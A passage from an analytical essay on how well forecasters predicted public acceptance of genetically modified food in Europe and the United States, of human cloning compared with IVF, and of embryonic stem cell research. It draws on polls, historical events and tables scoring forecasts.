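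Organised opposition spread quickly. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against gene technology in food and farming. Austria and Luxembourg banned a modified maize that the European Union (EU) had approved. That September, less than eighteen months after allowing unlabelled modified soya, the EU decided to require labels on many foods made from it. *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe*, in The Irish Times, described unease spreading from Britain, with France putting a hold on a modified maize and Denmark slowing the introduction of GM crops.

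Monsanto spent £1 million on advertisements in the British press in the summer of 1998, but public opinion of genetically modified food got worse. The pollster Stan Greenberg had been tracking opinion for the company, and Greenpeace obtained his results. According to BioWorld, the share of Britons who found modified food unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998. Farmers Weekly's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gives the earlier figure as 35%. Greenberg described an "ongoing collapse of public support" and admitted that his team had repeatedly thought opinion had reached its low point. The company kept forecasting a recovery that did not come, even though it had private polls and a strong motive to read them correctly.

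*GM Foods* (Birks, 2000) reports that alarming headlines peaked over ten days in February 1999. They followed claims by the scientist Árpád Pusztai that modified potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. By that summer, most large British supermarkets had promised to remove modified ingredients from their own brands, and the labelled purée had been withdrawn from sale. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004.

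By 2002 Monsanto no longer expected any progress in Europe before 2005, The Guardian reported. Imports of newly approved crops resumed slightly earlier than that, but a single modified maize, grown mostly in Spain, is still almost the only GM crop in European fields.

However, Europe never stopped using GM crops. Its farmers import about 30 million tonnes of soya a year, most of it modified, and feed it to their animals. Meat, milk and eggs from these animals don't need a GM label. Uptake therefore looks very low in European supermarkets, even though GM crops are very common in animal feed.

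### The Eurobarometer surveys

The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, covered biotechnology in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010. Interviewers questioned about 1,000 people in each member country. In every round, they asked whether biotechnology or genetic engineering would improve people's way of life over the next twenty years, have no effect, or make things worse. From 1996 they also described particular uses. The item on food was "using modern biotechnology in the production of foods", for example to raise their protein content, make them keep longer or change their taste. Respondents said whether this was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether society should encourage it.

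General optimism about biotechnology would have been a misleading basis for forecasting the European market for modified food. *Public Attitudes towards Agricultural Biotechnology* (Hoban, 2004) reports that optimism fell from 1991 to 1999 but had returned to its early-1990s level by 2002. That year, 44% of Europeans expected biotechnology to improve life, 17% expected it to make things worse, and a quarter didn't know. But most still opposed modified food, and supporters outnumbered opponents in only four of the fifteen countries (Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Finland).

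Between 1996 and 1999, support for GM food fell in every EU country except Sweden and Austria, where it was already very low. In *Biotechnology and the European public*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues analysed the 1999 survey, which found widespread opposition to GM food but continued support for medical uses of biotechnology. A general fear of genetics is therefore unlikely to explain the opposition. In 2010, 23% of Europeans agreed that the development of GM food should be encouraged, and 61% disagreed.

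Worry about modified food has probably declined, but the figures in the review *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* don't show by how much. The review reports that reluctance about such food fell from 86% in 1999 to 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019, but these figures appear to come from different questions. The 2010 figure matches the share of people who said they were worried about modified organisms in food. The 2019 figure matches the share who had heard of modified ingredients, and only 27% then named them as one of their main concerns.

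### Why the two reactions differed

The best-known attempt to explain the difference is "Worlds Apart?", which the social psychologist George Gaskell and colleagues published in *Science* in July 1999. They compared press coverage, regulation and survey results, using the 1996 Eurobarometer and a 1997 American survey. They suggested that Europeans had seen more coverage and trusted their regulators less. Two bibliographic indexes mark the article as retracted, so it is safer to test each explanation on other evidence.

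Many writers begin with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which probably made official assurances about modified soya less believable, especially in Britain, but did not make people refuse modified food automatically. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance about beef, the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people, and the first modified soya arrived that autumn. However, the tomato purée sold well during the worst of the BSE scare, and Austria, which had some of the strongest opposition in Europe, did not find a BSE case until 2001. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* also cites an earlier scandal, in which hospitals in several countries gave patients blood contaminated with HIV, but American patients received contaminated blood too.

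Another problem with explaining the difference by distrust of regulators is that Americans were distrustful too. In 1986 they preferred the word of an environmental group to that of a federal agency by more than two to one. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* describes very similar rankings of trust on the two continents, with scientists and doctors near the top and industry near the bottom. But American environmental groups gained less from this distrust in the 1990s. Hoban found that their credibility dropped sharply between 1992 and 1994, while the government's tended to rise.

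Another explanation is that shoppers had nothing to gain. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, challenged the usual view that opponents had overestimated the danger. They argued that many people rejected modified food because they saw no benefit in it, and so had no reason to weigh up the risk. The success of the cheap purée supports this. So does a later experiment in which researchers offered fruit at roadside stalls in New Zealand and five European countries, with some of it labelled as modified and free of pesticides. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotechnology, reports in *Acceptance of GM Food* that a significant share of Europeans seemed willing to choose the modified fruit if it was cheaper and offered some benefit. But American shoppers gained no more from herbicide-tolerant soya than Europeans did, so the lack of benefit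 can explain why Europeans refused it but not why Americans reacted differently.

The purée and the soya also differed in whether people could avoid them. Thompson argued that buying a product shows ethical acceptance only if buyers know what it is and can choose something else, which he called "exit". Someone with an allergy who buys a cake labelled "may contain coconut oil" has accepted a risk, but someone who doesn't know that the cake contains modified soya has not. Europeans had exit with the purée and lost it with the soya, and the protests followed. Americans did not have it either, though, and most didn't know they were eating modified food. Nettleton complained that the purée was removed even though shoppers could avoid it, and she took this as proof that campaigners had never really wanted labels.

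Press coverage surely spread the alarm. Durant and Lindsey (2000) examined it for the British Parliament in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, but they studied the first half of 1999, after much of the change had happened. Greenberg had already measured a rise of 13 points or more in the year to September 1998. Earlier stories, including an article by Prince Charles in June 1998, may have contributed to that rise, but the wave of headlines in February 1999 cannot have caused it.

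Other writers look to politics and business rather than consumers for an explanation. In *The Politics of Genetically Engineered Foods*, Bereano and Kraus answered *Science*'s question by pointing to a clash of economic, scientific and cultural interests over world trade. The political scientists Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel, in a paper summarised by Just Food, argued that BSE had opened a "political window" for opponents and that Europe had less to lose. In 1996–97 Europe had about 485 biotechnology companies with 39,000 employees, compared with about 1,300 companies and 153,000 employees in the United States. This helps to explain why European ministers gave way sooner, but it does much less to explain why Austrians signed a petition.

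Several of these causes probably combined. Unlabelled soya with no benefit to the buyer reached Europe months after the BSE scandal, when campaigners were strong, supermarkets were competing for nervous customers, and few jobs depended on the technology. With only two continents to compare, nobody can work out how much each cause contributed. Comparisons within Europe are more useful, and they suggest that BSE was not the main cause.

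### Asking small groups to discuss it

Two British exercises tried to find out what people would think after learning about the subject. In November 1994 the Science Museum in London ran a consensus conference on plant biotechnology. The organisers chose 16 people from the several hundred who had answered advertisements. They spent two weekends preparing, questioned experts in public and wrote a report that gave the technology qualified support and asked for clear labels on modified food.

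Sixteen volunteers can't represent a country. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 25 percentage points, and people willing to spend several weekends discussing plant genetics are unusual. The exercise still shed light on people's reasons. The panel's support depended partly on labelling, and the soya arrived unlabelled less than two years later.

Researchers at Lancaster University gave a sharper warning, based on group discussions held in 1996. Their report, *Uncertain World* (March 1997), concluded that unease about modified food was deeper than it seemed and likely to grow. The participants doubted official assurances and felt they had been given no say. *The politics of GM food* (ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, 1999), a briefing from Britain's public funder of social research, traces the university's work on the subject to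 1995 and blames the crisis partly on officials' mistaken view of the public. Reuters (1999) reported the researchers' complaint that the government had underestimated people's intelligence.

In the summer of 2003 the British government held a much larger public debate, called "GM Nation?". Its organisers counted about 675 meetings and received nearly 37,000 questionnaires. Of the people who returned them, 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and 86% were unhappy about eating modified food. Critics objected that anyone could attend and that committed opponents had done so in large numbers. Soon afterwards, researchers from the University of East Anglia surveyed a representative sample and found weaker opposition than the debate had suggested, though opponents still outnumbered supporters, with 36% opposed to modified food, 13% in favour and 39% neither.

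The organisers had foreseen the criticism and also recruited 77 people to reflect the general population. These people met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about GM crops and then met again. Most became more willing to accept that the crops could have some benefits, but also more worried about the risks. This was a direct test of Godown's claim that knowledge dispels concern, and the result contradicted it, though the sample was very small. According to Durant and Legge (2005), American companies and the US government were meanwhile running information campaigns abroad based on the same assumption.

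In March 2004 ministers decided to allow one variety of genetically modified maize anyway. Its maker, Bayer, gave up on it within weeks because of the conditions attached to the approval.

### American doubts and American shopping

In the United States, farmers adopted genetically modified crops as quickly as the industry had hoped. By 2001, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology, modified seed accounted for over half of the soybean crop, a quarter of the corn and more than 70% of the cotton. The share is now above 90% for all three crops.

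Approval of genetically modified crops fell, but sales of food made from them continued. Hoban asked the same question about insect-protected crops in several years, and 63% of respondents found them acceptable in 1992, 67% in 1994 and 51% in 2000. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought genetically modified foods were worse for health than other foods rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018.

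One reason is that few people knew what they were buying. A 2001 survey for Pew found that only 14% of Americans believed, correctly, that more than half of the food in supermarkets contained modified ingredients. At first 29% called such food safe, 25% called it unsafe, and almost half had no opinion. After interviewers told them how common it was, nearly half said it was safe and 21% said it was unsafe. Some people evidently reasoned that if they had been eating it for years, it could not be very dangerous. Others were angry that nobody had told them.

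Whether Americans said they wanted labels on genetically modified food depended on how pollsters asked. About two-thirds wanted them when an interviewer suggested the idea, but 40% also wanted labels on products containing hybrid corn, which farmers had grown for decades. When interviewers asked what else should be on food labels without suggesting an answer, 2% mentioned genetic modification.

In 1998 Thompson described two possible futures. If Americans put a high value on choosing for themselves, unlabeled food was a "powder keg" that might explode once they noticed it. If Europe's reaction came from its own recent shocks, American markets would stay calm. They mostly did, despite several events that could have provoked a backlash. In 2000 companies recalled taco shells and other foods after tests found StarLink, a modified corn that regulators had approved only for animals. California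 voters narrowly rejected compulsory labels in 2012. Vermont introduced them in 2016, and federal law has required a "bioengineered" label on many foods since 2022.

Vermont's labels on modified food tested the argument about exit. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that after the labels appeared, opposition to modified food fell by about 19% there compared with the rest of the country. Food companies had warned that labels would frighten people. The result comes from only one small state, but it suggests that the companies had misjudged the effect of labels. Thompson had also predicted niche markets for people who wanted to avoid modified food, and tens of thousands of American products now carry a "non-GMO" seal.

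American acceptance of genetically modified crops is more limited than the acreage planted with them suggests. Monsanto stopped selling its modified potato in 2001 after processors and fast-food chains rejected it, and it shelved a modified wheat in 2004, partly because foreign buyers didn't want it. By the late 2000s many American supermarkets had also stopped using milk from cows treated with BST. The modified crops that succeeded are mostly turned into animal feed, oil, sweetener or cloth.

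### Gene-edited crops

Gene editing changes an organism's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding DNA from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited crops fell under the existing law on genetically modified organisms. A forecaster reasoning by analogy would have expected edited crops to stay out of Europe for as long as earlier genetically modified crops had.

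The EU changed course on 17 June 2026 with a law that divides gene-edited plants into two categories, announced in the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The law treats plants like ordinary crops if they have a limited number of changes that could have come about through conventional breeding. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the strict GM rules. At Parliament's request, the easier category excludes plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or produce an insecticide, the traits that started the dispute in the 1990s. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no such route to approval.

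The law applies only two years after it enters into force, so the easier route will not open before the summer of 2028 (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). Clarke described the vote as a green light for selling edited crops (*EU lawmakers vote to commercialise gene-edited crops*, Farmers Weekly, 2026). Opponents complained that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders" (EUbusiness, *New GMOs*, 2026). Bags of seed in the first category will carry a label, but food made from the plants will not, just as food made from the soya had no label in 1996.

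Recent surveys give some reason to expect a milder reaction to genome-edited food than to earlier genetically modified food. *Genome editing for food* (2021) reports a study by researchers in Göttingen and British Columbia that found only minor differences between Germany, Italy, Austria, Canada and the United States. In all five countries, people accepted edited crops more readily than edited livestock. In Norway, which is outside the EU, 68% of consumers in one survey were positive about editing crops to cut pesticide use and prevent losses.

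Older evidence is less encouraging. A comparison by Jayson Lusk and Anne Rozan, cited in *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?*, found that about 77% of Americans but only 38% of the French accepted adding a gene from the same kind of plant, one of the mildest changes possible. Trust may also not help as simply as companies hope. In *Understanding Acceptance of Genome-Edited Crops and Foods*, a 2026 study of Italians, people who trusted science had more favourable attitudes to edited food. But among people with equally favourable attitudes, those with more trust were slightly less willing to buy it. All of these polls were hypothetical for Europeans, who have never been able to buy such food in a shop.

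### Verdicts by place and outcome

None of these forecasters gave a probability, so this section has no Brier scores either. Several forecasts were right about either America or Europe and wrong about the other.

| Forecast | Place and outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists, 1977: strict laws will hold back gene research | United States, legal permission | Wrong, though their lobbying may have helped |
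| Office of Technology Assessment, 1987: distrust of agencies could become a stumbling block | United States, organised opposition | Mostly wrong: campaigns were weak and sales grew |
| The same warning, applied abroad | Britain, organised opposition | Would have been right, but the office was writing about Americans |
| Godown, 1987: knowledge dispels concern | Britain, approval | Wrong for most of the 77 people in the 2003 groups |
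| London panel, 1994: qualified support, with labels | Britain, approval | A good guide to the conditions people set, from a tiny sample |
| Hoban, 1996: never an issue for the vast majority | United States, uptake | Right |
| The same forecast | United States, approval | Too confident: acceptance of insect-protected crops was 16 points lower by 2000 |
| European Commission, 1996: no label needed (implied) | EU, legal permission | Wrong within eighteen months |
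| Monsanto, about 1996: nobody will care about plant breeding | EU, all four outcomes | Badly wrong, except for animal feed |
| Lancaster researchers, 1997: unease will grow | Britain, approval and organised opposition | Right |
| Thompson, 1998: a powder keg or continued calm | United States, organised opposition | Calm, but he did not say which was likelier |
| Monsanto, 2002: no progress until 2005 | EU, legal permission | Close for imports, far too hopeful for planting |

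Monsanto's mistake in Europe was easy to make, because American farmers wanted the seed, American shoppers had barely reacted, and British shoppers were buying the purée. But the company had no evidence about how Europeans would react to a modified ingredient that did not benefit them and that they could not avoid. The panel in London had come close to answering that question two years before the first shipment.

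## Human cloning: whether it followed the path of IVF

In February 1997, the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues had removed the nucleus, which holds almost all of a cell's genes, from an egg and then fused the egg with an udder cell from an adult ewe. The egg developed as if a sperm had fertilised it. Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Most biologists had thought this was impossible, because adult cells have switched off the genes they don't need. The method was very inefficient, producing one lamb from 277 transferred nuclei and 29 embryos placed in ewes.

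If the method worked in people, it could serve two purposes. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a womb to produce a child. In research cloning, the embryo would never enter a womb, and scientists would take cells from it when it was a few days old. People who expected cloning to repeat the history of IVF were mostly thinking of reproductive cloning.

### Forecasts that people would accept it

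Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, made the best-known case that human cloning would follow the path of IVF in *Remaking Eden* (1997). He expected cloning to be used by infertile couples, and by single women and lesbian couples who wanted to avoid sperm donors. In *Send in the clones*, Treneman suggested to him that clinics might offer it in about 15 years. Silver nodded, though he thought few people would use them. In Frontline's *Lee Silver*, an interview from about 1999, he said human cloning would arrive within ten years. He also predicted that clinics would drop the word "clone", much as hospitals had dropped "nuclear" from the name of magnetic resonance imaging.

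Silver told Frontline that the "yikes" factor is often misleading, and gave IVF as his example. He said that in 1978 the vast majority of Americans told pollsters they would never consider IVF, even if they were infertile. That is wrong, because about half of the respondents in the Harris and Gallup polls that August said they would consider it or use it. Silver was predicting that opinion on cloning would reverse as he thought opinion on IVF had, but the IVF polls do not show that reversal.

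"Cloning Can't Be Stopped", published in Technology Review in 2002, made the bolder forecast that human cloning "will almost surely happen", probably first outside the United States, and that people would come to accept it as they had accepted artificial insemination, IVF and surrogacy. This acceptance depended on cloning becoming reliably safe for mother and child, after which demand would probably overcome the remaining moral objections. The article cited the 6% or 7% of American adults who approved of cloning as a sign of that demand, but approving of a procedure is very different from wanting it. *Popular Cloning Versus Scientific Cloning in Ethical Debates* (Silver, 2000) offered even weaker evidence of demand, citing a dozen letters from single women and lesbian couples.

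Reason's *It's Alive!* (2004) generalized the analogy, arguing that moral alarmists dominate the debate while a technology is speculative but lose influence once people can see its benefits. Its evidence was 200,000 American IVF babies, 10,000 babies born to surrogates and more than 1,000 born after genetic tests on embryos. But all these techniques had already succeeded, so they could hardly show what happens to techniques that fail. Henig's 2003 comparison of the two debates was more cautious. She saw the same fears in both but granted that the people who had called IVF a slippery slope had a point.

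Some experts doubted that cloning would find many customers. Jamie Grifo, who ran the fertility clinic at New York University, said in Frontline's *Human cloning* that he couldn't think of a patient for whom it would be the best treatment. Asked whether clinics would offer it to a small number of patients in 20 to 50 years, he said, "I doubt it," though he allowed that somebody might. The bioethicist George Annas told the same programme that there was no money in it, because couples want a child who combines the two of them. In the London Review of Books, the philosopher Philip Kitcher wrote that fertility clinics might well adopt cloning, but he expected its use to be marginal because most patients would have alternatives. Grifo's forecast has held up best. He was the only one of the three who treated infertile patients, and he based his forecast on what they needed rather than on what the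 public would tolerate.

### Kass on repugnance

Leon Kass, who had called for a moratorium on IVF in 1971, published an essay against human cloning in The New Republic in June 1997. He expanded it in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998). His central claim was that widespread horror at a practice is good initial evidence that the practice is wrong, so those who want to permit it must make the case for it. He pointed out that hardly anyone can fully justify their horror at incest or cannibalism, and that we don't take the horror less seriously because of this.

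Kass conceded that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But his essay gives no reliable way to tell wise revulsion from unwise revulsion. Many white Americans once felt the same immediate horror at interracial marriage. Kass also gave reasons for his view. He repeated an objection he had once made to IVF, that the first attempt would be a dangerous experiment on a child who could not consent. He also argued that a cloned child would live in the shadow of a person with the same genes, and that the parents would have chosen those genes as a manufacturer chooses a design. Silver replied that genes do not fix how a life turns out, that many children already look and behave like one parent, and that millions of families do well without the usual genetic ties.

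Kass was rather pessimistic about whether the revulsion would last, and none of this was a forecast that it would. He thought films, jokes and IVF itself had weakened people's resistance, complained of "moral fatigue" in the reaction to Dolly, and quoted Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov on man's ability to get used to everything. He expected few people to use cloning at first, because it would be expensive and need many eggs and surrogate mothers. Later, if the law allowed it, free choice alone could make it "more than a marginal practice". Lasting public hostility would therefore count against his fears about the public, and it could not show that his moral argument was right.

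### The babies who were promised

In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist who had worked on fertility treatments, announced that he would open a Human Clone Clinic, make it profitable and copy it in ten or twenty American cities. He told National Public Radio that people would get used to cloning, then accept it, and perhaps embrace it. *Excerpts from Palca's Report* states that Seed had no money, no firm commitment from doctors and no willing couple. However, Seed claimed to have chosen four couples from six volunteer couples, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Announces Plans for the First Human Clone*. He predicted as many as 200,000 clones a year once he had perfected the process, according to SME's *Alarmed Clinton wants ban on human cloning*.

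Three years later Panos Zavos, a reproductive physiologist in Kentucky, and Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, promised a cloned baby within 12 to 24 months, as *Knock knock* (2001) records. The Raelians, a religious group who believe that aliens created humanity, also had a cloning project, called Clonaid. Wired (2001) reported their claim that an American couple would pay $500,000 for a clone of their dead baby. In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, but it never let outside scientists test her DNA. The writer David Rorvik had made a similar claim in 1978, in a book about the cloning of an American millionaire that turned out to be a hoax.

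These forecasts are easier to check than most, because several had deadlines:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, January 1998 | A human clone, if he could find the money | Mid-1999 | None |
| Zavos and Antinori, early 2001 | A cloned baby | Early 2003 | None confirmed |
| Silver, about 1999 | Human cloning | About 2009 | None confirmed |
| Silver, about 1998 | Clinics that offer cloning | About 2013 | None |
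| 45% of Americans, February 2001 | Human cloning will be possible | 2011 | No confirmed case |
| About 60% of Americans, September 1998 | Human cloning will not be commonplace | 2025 | Right |

The last two rows come from polls reported in *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning* (Jones and Carroll, 2001). Predicting that cloning would not be commonplace in 2025 was easier than naming the year of the first birth, so the public's success doesn't prove that it understood the subject better than Silver. Still, most Americans correctly expected less from cloning than its advocates did.

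Biology accounts for part of the delay. Silver expected doctors to rush into cloning because in the early 1990s they had started injecting single sperm into eggs without waiting for proof that it was safe. But that technique worked well almost at once, while cloned embryos of most species usually die before birth or soon after. It took until 2024 for Chinese scientists to report a cloned rhesus monkey that had survived to adulthood. A fertility doctor who tried to clone a person would need many women to go through failed pregnancies.

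### Bans, and the missing American one

President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans within days of the news about Dolly. In June 1997 his National Bioethics Advisory Commission called human cloning morally unacceptable "at this time", on safety grounds, and recommended a ban that Congress would review after three to five years. Kass thought the commission's position was far too weak.

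Seed probably did more than Kass to bring about legislation. Times Higher Education reported that within a week of his announcement, Clinton, the US Congress and the French president Jacques Chirac were calling for bans. Only Britain and Germany then had laws that prevented human cloning. Nineteen European countries signed a treaty against it the same month. By 2002, according to Technology Review, 24 countries had made human cloning illegal, including Japan, India, Brazil and South Africa. Iklé had warned that a prediction can nullify the event it predicts, and Seed's is a good example. He forecast acceptance so loudly that governments acted against cloning, although they might well have done so later without him.

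The United States still has no federal ban on human cloning. The House of Representatives passed one in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never did. Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloned babies, but the bills would also have outlawed research cloning, and enough senators wanted to protect that to stop them from passing. Silver explained the deadlock to Frontline, saying that religious conservatives wanted sweeping bans, other conservatives disliked any regulation, and Democrats were guarding reproductive choice, so "you end up with no laws at all." More than a dozen states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration has said since 1998 that nobody may attempt human cloning without its permission.

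The United Nations was divided on the same question. WWRN's *Poll Finds Strong Opposition to Cloning for Any Purpose* notes that in March 2005 it approved a declaration urging countries to ban every form of human cloning. The declaration is not binding, and it passed by only 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it, even though Parliament had made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001.

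Technology Review had suggested that an American ban might fail in court, because *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion, arguably stopped the state from interfering in how a woman reproduces. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, before anyone could clone a child safely, so the protection didn't last as long as a forecaster relying on it in 2002 needed.

### Thirty years of polls

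In 1993 American researchers split human embryos in the laboratory to make genetic twins. Time's *Cloning* reported a Time/CNN poll, taken after the news, in which 58% of Americans called cloning morally wrong and 63% said it was against God's will. Soon after Dolly was announced in 1997, another CNN/Time poll found that 93% thought cloning humans was a bad idea and 74% said it was against God's will. The comparison is rough because the earlier poll followed news of a milder technique, but opposition seems to have grown as cloning became a more realistic prospect, which is the opposite of what the IVF analogy would suggest.

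Silver argued that these polls measured dislike of something that cannot exist. In 1998 he described to an audience in Princeton how doctors might put the nucleus of a cell from an infertile man's testes into his wife's egg, and how the resulting boy would grow up to resemble his father. When asked, two-thirds said they would not call the boy a clone of his father, though he would be one by a biologist's definition. When Silver said on Scottish radio that identical twins were clones, an angry twin called in to deny it. Silver concluded that people hear "clone" and think of copies, armies or soulless androids.

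He was right that the word is misleading, as "test-tube baby" probably was before 1978. But he asked the Princeton audience whether the boy was a clone, not whether doctors should be allowed to create him. Other polls came closer to that question by naming a purpose. In February 2001 Time and CNN asked whether cloning would be justified to help infertile couples have children without adopting, and 20% said yes and 76% no, Jones and Carroll report. In Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998), 33% approved of cloning to give infertile couples more embryos for IVF, and 13% approved of cloning to let parents have a twin of their child later. When Harris asked women about IVF in 1978, mentioning childless married couples raised support from 52% to 85%. The same sympathetic purpose drew far less support for cloning, although only the IVF question followed a successful birth.

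The most careful forecasts of acceptance depended on cloning becoming safe, but only 14% of Americans who thought human cloning a bad idea in February 2001 said the technology was dangerous. About a third cited religion, 22% said it interfered with individuality, and 22% feared questionable uses. Perfect safety would therefore not have met most opponents' main objection. More or less religious teaching would not have changed the overall result much either, since over 80% of Americans opposed human cloning whether or not religion was important to them.

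Gallup has asked about moral acceptability almost every May since 2001:

| Year | Cloning humans is acceptable | Cloning humans is wrong | Cloning animals is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 88% | 31% |
| 2010 | 9% | 88% | 31% |
| 2018 | 16% | 81% | 40% |
| 2025 | 8% | 87% | 34% |
| 2026 | 9% | 86% | 27% |

Approval of human cloning rose slowly from 2001 to 2018, which advocates could have cited in their favour. Had that trend continued in a straight line, approval would have reached about 20% by 2026, more than double the actual figure. General conservatism does not fully explain the rejection. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, from June 2026, shows that Americans have become more accepting of most of the practices on its list over two decades, despite recent declines. Human cloning ranks with extramarital affairs at the bottom, and Democrats and Republicans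 hardly differ on it.

### The same answer before IVF and cloning

In 1969, a majority of Americans told Harris pollsters that test-tube babies were against God's will, but nine years later 60% favoured IVF. In 1997, a larger majority said the same of human cloning, and 29 years later 9% find it acceptable. The same early objection was therefore followed by acceptance of IVF but lasting rejection of cloning.

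This makes the answer weak evidence about what will happen next. Suppose a majority initially says "against God's will" about 80% of the technologies that people eventually reject, but only 40% of those they eventually accept. A forecaster who starts with even odds of acceptance should move to two to one in favour of rejection after hearing that answer. If the figure is 80% for both groups, the odds should not change. Two cases are far too few to estimate these percentages, but they show that a forecaster can't rely on the answer alone.

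If hostile polls don't help predict whether people will accept a technology, they can't support a forecast of acceptance any more than one of rejection. Yet advocates of cloning often treated hostile polls about it as a stage on the way to acceptance, because such polls had not stopped IVF. Forecasters have to look at other things, such as how many people need the technology and whether it works. IVF offered many couples their only chance of a child genetically related to both of them. Cloning can't offer that to anybody, because the child gets almost all its genes from one person.

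The advocates still have a good defence, because no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned child, the kind of event that supposedly changed minds about IVF. Some of them had said in advance that public acceptance depended on such a birth. According to *"Clone" derives from the Greek word for "twig"* (2011), a blog post, a doctor who was trying to clone babies for several couples told CNN in August 2002 that the public would find cloning less monstrous "once they see a baby". Technology Review forecast acceptance only if cloning became safe, which it has not. It seems fair to count the forecasts that cloning would happen by 2009 or 2013 as wrong, and to leave open the forecast that people will accept it once it is safe.

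The lack of a cloned baby only partly excuses the forecast that the public would come to accept cloning as it did IVF. First, nobody measured how much Louise Brown's birth changed opinion. Second, bad luck only partly explains why there has been no cloned baby. Edwards and Steptoe could keep trying for years because British law let them and they had plenty of patients. Would-be cloners faced bans, a fertility industry that had publicly rejected cloning, and very few customers. If public hostility helps prevent the first birth, it also prevents the only evidence that might reduce that hostility, which can then last for decades without anyone learning whether a healthy child would have ended it.

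### Cloned animals

Animals provide a partial test, because healthy clones of many species exist. Kass expected a rush to clone livestock, and breeders have since copied prize cattle, pigs and polo ponies, though high costs have kept the numbers small. In 2008 the Food and Drug Administration concluded that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were as safe as any other, and it required no special label. Clones are too expensive to eat, so farmers mainly use them for breeding, and some of the clones' ordinary offspring have entered the food supply without much notice. The European Parliament voted in 2015 to ban the cloning of farm animals and the sale of food from clones and their descendants, but the ban never became law.

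Pet cloning is more revealing because owners choose it openly. Jones and Carroll report that in an April 2001 Fox News poll, 16% of Americans thought it acceptable to clone a beloved dog or cat, compared with 32% for endangered species. The first cloned cat was born that December and the first cloned dog in 2005. An American company now clones either animal for about $50,000. In November 2025 the retired football player Tom Brady revealed that his dog was a clone of one that had died. Animal-welfare groups object to the business, but there has been no large campaign or federal law against it.

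Approval of animal cloning was 31% in 2001 and a record low of 27% in 2026, after dropping 13 points among Democrats in a single year. Animal cloning is legal in the United States and has had a little uptake, but this suggests that the existence of healthy clones is not enough to change people's minds. The evidence is imperfect, because few people have knowingly met a cloned animal, and animal cloning cannot give an infertile couple a child, whereas IVF can.

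The lack of protest may also depend on people not thinking about cloning. Health Canada had planned to let companies sell food from cloned cattle and pigs and their offspring without a special safety review. Shoppers and meat producers complained when they heard about the plan, many because the food would not be labelled, and Health Canada put it on hold in November 2025.

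## Embryonic stem cells: a moral dispute and how it developed

The senators who blocked a complete ban on human cloning wanted to protect research cloning, mainly because it might supply embryonic stem cells. These cells come from an embryo a few days old. They can divide indefinitely in a laboratory dish and develop into nearly any kind of cell in the body, including heart muscle cells, nerve cells and insulin-producing cells. Adult stem cells are more limited. Those in bone marrow, for example, normally produce only blood cells.

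James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin announced the first human embryonic stem cells in November 1998. They used embryos that couples had donated after IVF. At about five days old, such an embryo is a hollow ball of a hundred or so cells, with a small clump inside that could develop into a fetus. The scientists removed the clump, which destroyed the embryo, and grew its cells into "lines", populations that laboratories can multiply and share for years. The same month, John Gearhart of Johns Hopkins University reported similar cells from aborted fetuses.

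Some people objected to destroying embryos, however many patients might benefit, because they believed an embryo has the moral status of a person. Others saw no harm in using embryos that clinics were going to throw away. People on both sides also made predictions.

### What people expected

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing within a month, which the Senate Committee on Appropriations published as *Stem Cell Research* (1999). Senator Tom Harkin said the cells could reduce the demand for organ donors, but that without federal support the benefits "could be delayed or even denied to patients". Harold Varmus, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), listed Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's, stroke, diabetes and arthritis among the conditions the cells might treat. California Healthline's *STEM CELLS* quotes him as saying there was "almost no realm of medicine that might not be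 touched". According to The Scientist's *Stem Cell Scientists Caution*, some of the researchers cringed at reports that they would soon be growing organs in petri dishes.

President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to review human stem cell research. Its report, *Ethical Issues in Human Stem Cell Research* (1999), put treatments "some years away". It recommended federal funding for research on fetal tissue and leftover IVF embryos, but not on embryos created for research, whether by IVF or cloning. Congress never turned the proposals into law, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

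Four predictions about the dispute were common by 2001:

- The prospect of cures would win the public over. Gallup (2001) thought opponents could face an "uphill battle", because 82% of Americans considered it very important to find cures and only 30% considered it very important to keep embryos out of research.
- The country would stay divided, as it was over abortion. The commission thought that no single policy could easily bridge the differences.
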